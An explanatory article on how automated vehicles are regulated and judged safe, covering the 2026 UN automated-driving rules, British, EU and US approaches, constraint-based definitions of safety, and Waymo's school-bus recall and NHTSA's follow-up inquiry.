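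A sub-claim about reaction time alone would be much easier to defend. In Santa Monica, the girl probably came into view about 7.4 metres ahead of the Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph. That collision would have refuted a company's claim that its taxi could stop for a child at 7 metres, but supported the narrower claim that its taxi brakes sooner than an attentive person.

Some claims need a count of successes as well as failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a taxi wrongly passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation. A fleet that met 100 stopped buses a day would need 30 school days, and would have to start again after an update that could affect this behaviour.

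### What the United Nations adopted

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale and recognises other members' approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but China, Japan and the United States also take part.

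The draft global regulation's central principle is that an automated driving system must be free of unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The manufacturer must argue in a safety case that its system meets this standard. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of the global technical regulation, lists simulation, test tracks and real roads as the sources of evidence.

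The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the two texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Fixed tests would be easier to enforce, but developers could train their software to pass them. With a safety case, the authority has to judge whether the evidence supports the argument, so it needs experts who can recognise gaps in that argument.

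Auditors also examine the manufacturer. Its safety management system must cover the whole life of the product, according to UN News. They might check who can block a software release, or what happens when a test driver reports a problem. This can expose a careless company before its cars hurt anyone, but a company with good procedures can still approve a bad design. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report on their performance, and each car must record safety data.

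The competent and careful driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes driving while drunk or looking at a phone. But the competent and careful driver is hypothetical and can't be observed directly. A proposal for the official guidance, published by GlobalAutoRegs, would treat this driver as a general point of comparison and have manufacturers explain how they apply it, taking account of national differences. Manufacturers could combine several methods, and the guidance would not treat any one as better by default.

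The manufacturer's choice of comparison driver could decide the result. According to estimates for the Santa Monica collision, the Waymo did better than an attentive driver approaching at the same 17 mph, but worse than one who had slowed to 13 mph because of the school. An authority therefore has to examine how the manufacturer made that choice.

A car that cannot continue must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for a minimal risk condition. In April, SAE International pointed out a gap in the reporting duty. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would have to report a car that fails to reach this condition when necessary, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place. The regulation does not define what makes a place unsafe. Manufacturers would also not have to report conflicts with other road users on the way there. A taxi that stops in a motorway lane could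 count as a success as long as nobody hits it. SAE was commenting on a draft, and UNECE (2026) lists changes to the fallback requirements among the last amendments before the vote.

UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, while *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European car-parts suppliers' association CLEPA, gave late 2026 or early 2027. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, sets the date for Regulation 185. It gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation enters into force when that period ends, on about 30 January 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation yet, is not bound on that date. The global technical regulation takes effect only as countries write it into their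 own law.

### Britain, the European Union and the United States

The European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to document that their system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users, in the relevant scenarios and throughout the system's lifetime. Manufacturers must also have a safety management system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026.

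Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same benchmark as the UN. The government must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall. A car that only matched a careful driver could contribute to that aim by replacing a worse driver.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their cars to federal standards that consist mostly of tests for conventional safety features. NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. According to Koopman and Widen, it looks for incidents with something in common, and has not historically considered whether a vehicle reduces risk overall. NHTSA could therefore find a defect even in a fleet with a far better injury record than human drivers.

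The American representative supported the UN work and planned to publish the draft global regulation for public comment. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as justifying that a vehicle is "sufficiently safe for market introduction". American manufacturers do not need a regulator to agree that a vehicle is safe enough, so adopting the global regulation would change more in the United States than in Europe.

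### Constraints instead of a list of hazards

Koopman and Widen argue that the industry's standards still assume a human driver who deals with whatever the engineers left out. A driver notices that a road is flooded, turns back when the weather gets too bad, makes way for an ambulance and knows which laws apply. Without a driver, the car has to do all of this, and much of it never appears in a list of hazards.

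They especially criticise limiting a safety claim to the operational design domain, the conditions in which a car is designed to drive. A car designed for dry weather may be caught in a cloudburst, and the people around it still need protection. The car must therefore recognise that it has left its domain and respond acceptably. This is hard for software trained on examples, because it may not recognise what the examples lacked. For instance, it might treat the yellow tape round an emergency scene as harmless plastic and drive through it.

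A car can also do harm without colliding with anything. San Francisco's emergency services reported 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a number that later rose to 74. Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively showed that any of these cases had injured someone, but a delayed fire engine puts people at risk. Eleven of the 74 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with some of the most emergency calls in the country. Given that call volume, the figure is not evidence that the cars behaved worse there, but it does mean that people who already face more emergencies also faced a larger share of the interference.

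Their solution is to define safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low overall risk is only one. Others could include Koopman's minimum requirements, such as obeying the law. They give the example of a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph until a recall. Even if a study found that this prevented rear-end crashes, they expect people would regard a car designed to break the law as an unreasonable risk. They would also count blocked streets and similar harm to society as losses, and use the term "acceptable safety" instead of "safe" alone.

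Constraints can replace some difficult calculations. A car cannot work out how a 30-second delay will affect a fire several streets away, but it can follow a rule to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine approaches with its siren on, even if it estimates a low risk of collision. It can also keep off a street where another robotaxi is stuck.

But someone still has to think of each constraint, just as someone has to think of each hazard, so a list of constraints will have gaps too. Constraints can also conflict, as when a car can make way for a fire engine only by crossing a red light. The wider definitions are most useful for harms that people already know about but the older standards leave out. For unknown harms, Koopman and Widen rely on feedback from the road and updates throughout the vehicle's life.

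Regulators and industry bodies give a similar answer. The new UN rules require monitoring because no developer can foresee everything, and they allow manufacturers to update their safety cases as they learn. CLEPA praises the framework as technology-neutral and focused on outcomes, though it helped write the rules and its members sell parts for the vehicles. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, is more cautious. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, its advocacy director calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology. China's representative welcomes the rules but says more needs to be done, and describes national rules with additional, more detailed provisions.

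Anyone who gives this answer accepts that the public will encounter some hazards before engineers know about them. The answer is convincing only if companies detect problems quickly, find the right causes and check that their fixes work.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. One drove round the front of a bus, close to children who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Investigation* (2025), which opened the agency's inquiry on 17 October.

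The cause was a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the taxi on to clear the road. Waymo says that the feature, which was older than the release, had not caused this hazard before.

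Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. All affected cars had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. At NHTSA's reported rate of 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. On 10 December, it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

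This was fairly quick for a problem that appeared only after release. But on 5 December, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district counted 19 incidents in all.

The correction could not prevent a violation with a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

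The worked example's claim that a taxi stays stopped for a school bus had failed, but the narrower claim that the software no longer drives on to avoid holding up the bus may still have been true. Monitoring only for the original fault would have missed the January case. The safety case would also have needed evidence that remote assistants recognise a bus's signals correctly, or a rule that no answer from them can override a stop arm the car has detected.

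Five other vehicles passed the same bus at that stop. Waymo had said that its November update made its cars better than human drivers in such situations, and they may well be better than the average driver. But a competent and careful driver would have stayed stopped, so under that standard the other vehicles' behaviour does not excuse the Waymo car for passing the bus.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, a formal review of whether the correction was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) carried Reuters' report of the announcement on 9 November. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to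 Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Without the total, it is hard to tell from "a majority" whether the correction helped. The faulty behaviour lasted about eight weeks until all the cars had the update, and about 35 school weeks then passed before NHTSA opened the query. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole period and they were split almost evenly before and after the update was complete, the weekly number fell by more than three-quarters, although the fleet was growing. If nine in ten came after, the weekly number doubled. NHTSA has not concluded that the correction failed, and its review will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

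Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. Citations are an incomplete measure because they count only violations that a school district records and tickets, and schools were closed for part of those months. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the taxis wrongly passed, before and after each update. Waymo's cars may record enough to calculate this, but the public doesn't have the figure.

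While engineers look for a cause, a company can also keep its cars away from the danger, as Waymo did when it restricted freeway driving. According to NHTSA's recall letter, Waymo's software could allow cars to enter closed construction zones and continue at speed. The Austin school district had similarly asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. The taxi that passed the bus in January was driving through Austin at 7:55 on a school morning, with nobody on board.
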